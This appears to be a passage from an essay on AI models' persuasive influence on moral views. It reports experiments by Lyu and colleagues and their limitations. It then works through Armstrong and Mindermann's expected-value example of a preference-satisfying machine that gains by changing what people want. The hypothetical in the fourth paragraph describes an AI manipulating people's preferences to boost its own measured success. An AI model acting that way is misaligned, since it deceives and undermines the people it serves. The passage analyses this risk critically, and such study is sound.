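A difference of 0.90 means that the average person who had talked to the rule-based model was more reluctant to do harm than about 82% of those who had talked to the other model. A difference of 0.53 lowers that to about 70%. The difference in *D* shrank by about two-fifths and the difference in *U* by a quarter, which is more than the slight decay Lyu and colleagues describe. The effects are still large for a single session.

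The experiment had no group without a model, though practice alone can't explain why the two groups diverged. A more serious limitation is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Some may have remembered their answers or the model's arguments about particular cases, without changing how they would judge a new dilemma.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that talked to no model. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on *D* and 0.75 lower on *U*. Those who talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on *U*. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the models hadn't discussed, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimated that the rule-based model, by raising *D*, reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11.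 They found no such effect for the utilitarian model, perhaps because people who care about consequences disagree about what the consequences will be.

These policy effects are less certain than the shift in the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues could randomly assign people to models but not to values of *D*, so they had to assume that reluctance to harm caused the opposition to the policies. Something else about the participants might explain both. They also collected the ratings straight after the discussions, so it is unclear how long any change lasted.

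The models moved people in opposite directions, so their persuasiveness isn't evidence that they were right. The same is true of human teachers. Railton's students changed their minds about self-driving cars after he asked them a single question. But he teaches a few dozen students at a time, in a university where other lecturers disagree with him, whereas one popular model could push millions of people the same way.

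A machine designed to satisfy people's preferences may do better by changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen when the machine is uncertain which preferences are real. Suppose it can achieve a value of 10 by giving people what they want now. It could instead persuade them to want something much easier to provide, which would be worth 80 if the new preferences were the real ones and 8 if the old ones were. Even if the machine assigns only a 5% probability to the new preferences being real, the expected value of changing people's minds is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 8 = 11.6, which is more than 10. To prevent this, designers would need a way to tell real preferences from induced ones, and they can't do that from behaviour alone.

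A machine can entrench a bad rule without anything so deliberate. Suppose 60% of Marta's village thinks it is fine to underpay pickers, and the villagers start asking a model that gives the majority's verdict as the answer. If a tenth of the remaining dissenters change their minds each year, agreement rises to 64% after one year and 86% after ten. Developers who then collected new verdicts from the village would find much stronger support for the rule, and might train the next model to state it more confidently. Dissenters would have less reason to give in if the model reported the original split and included the pickers' views.
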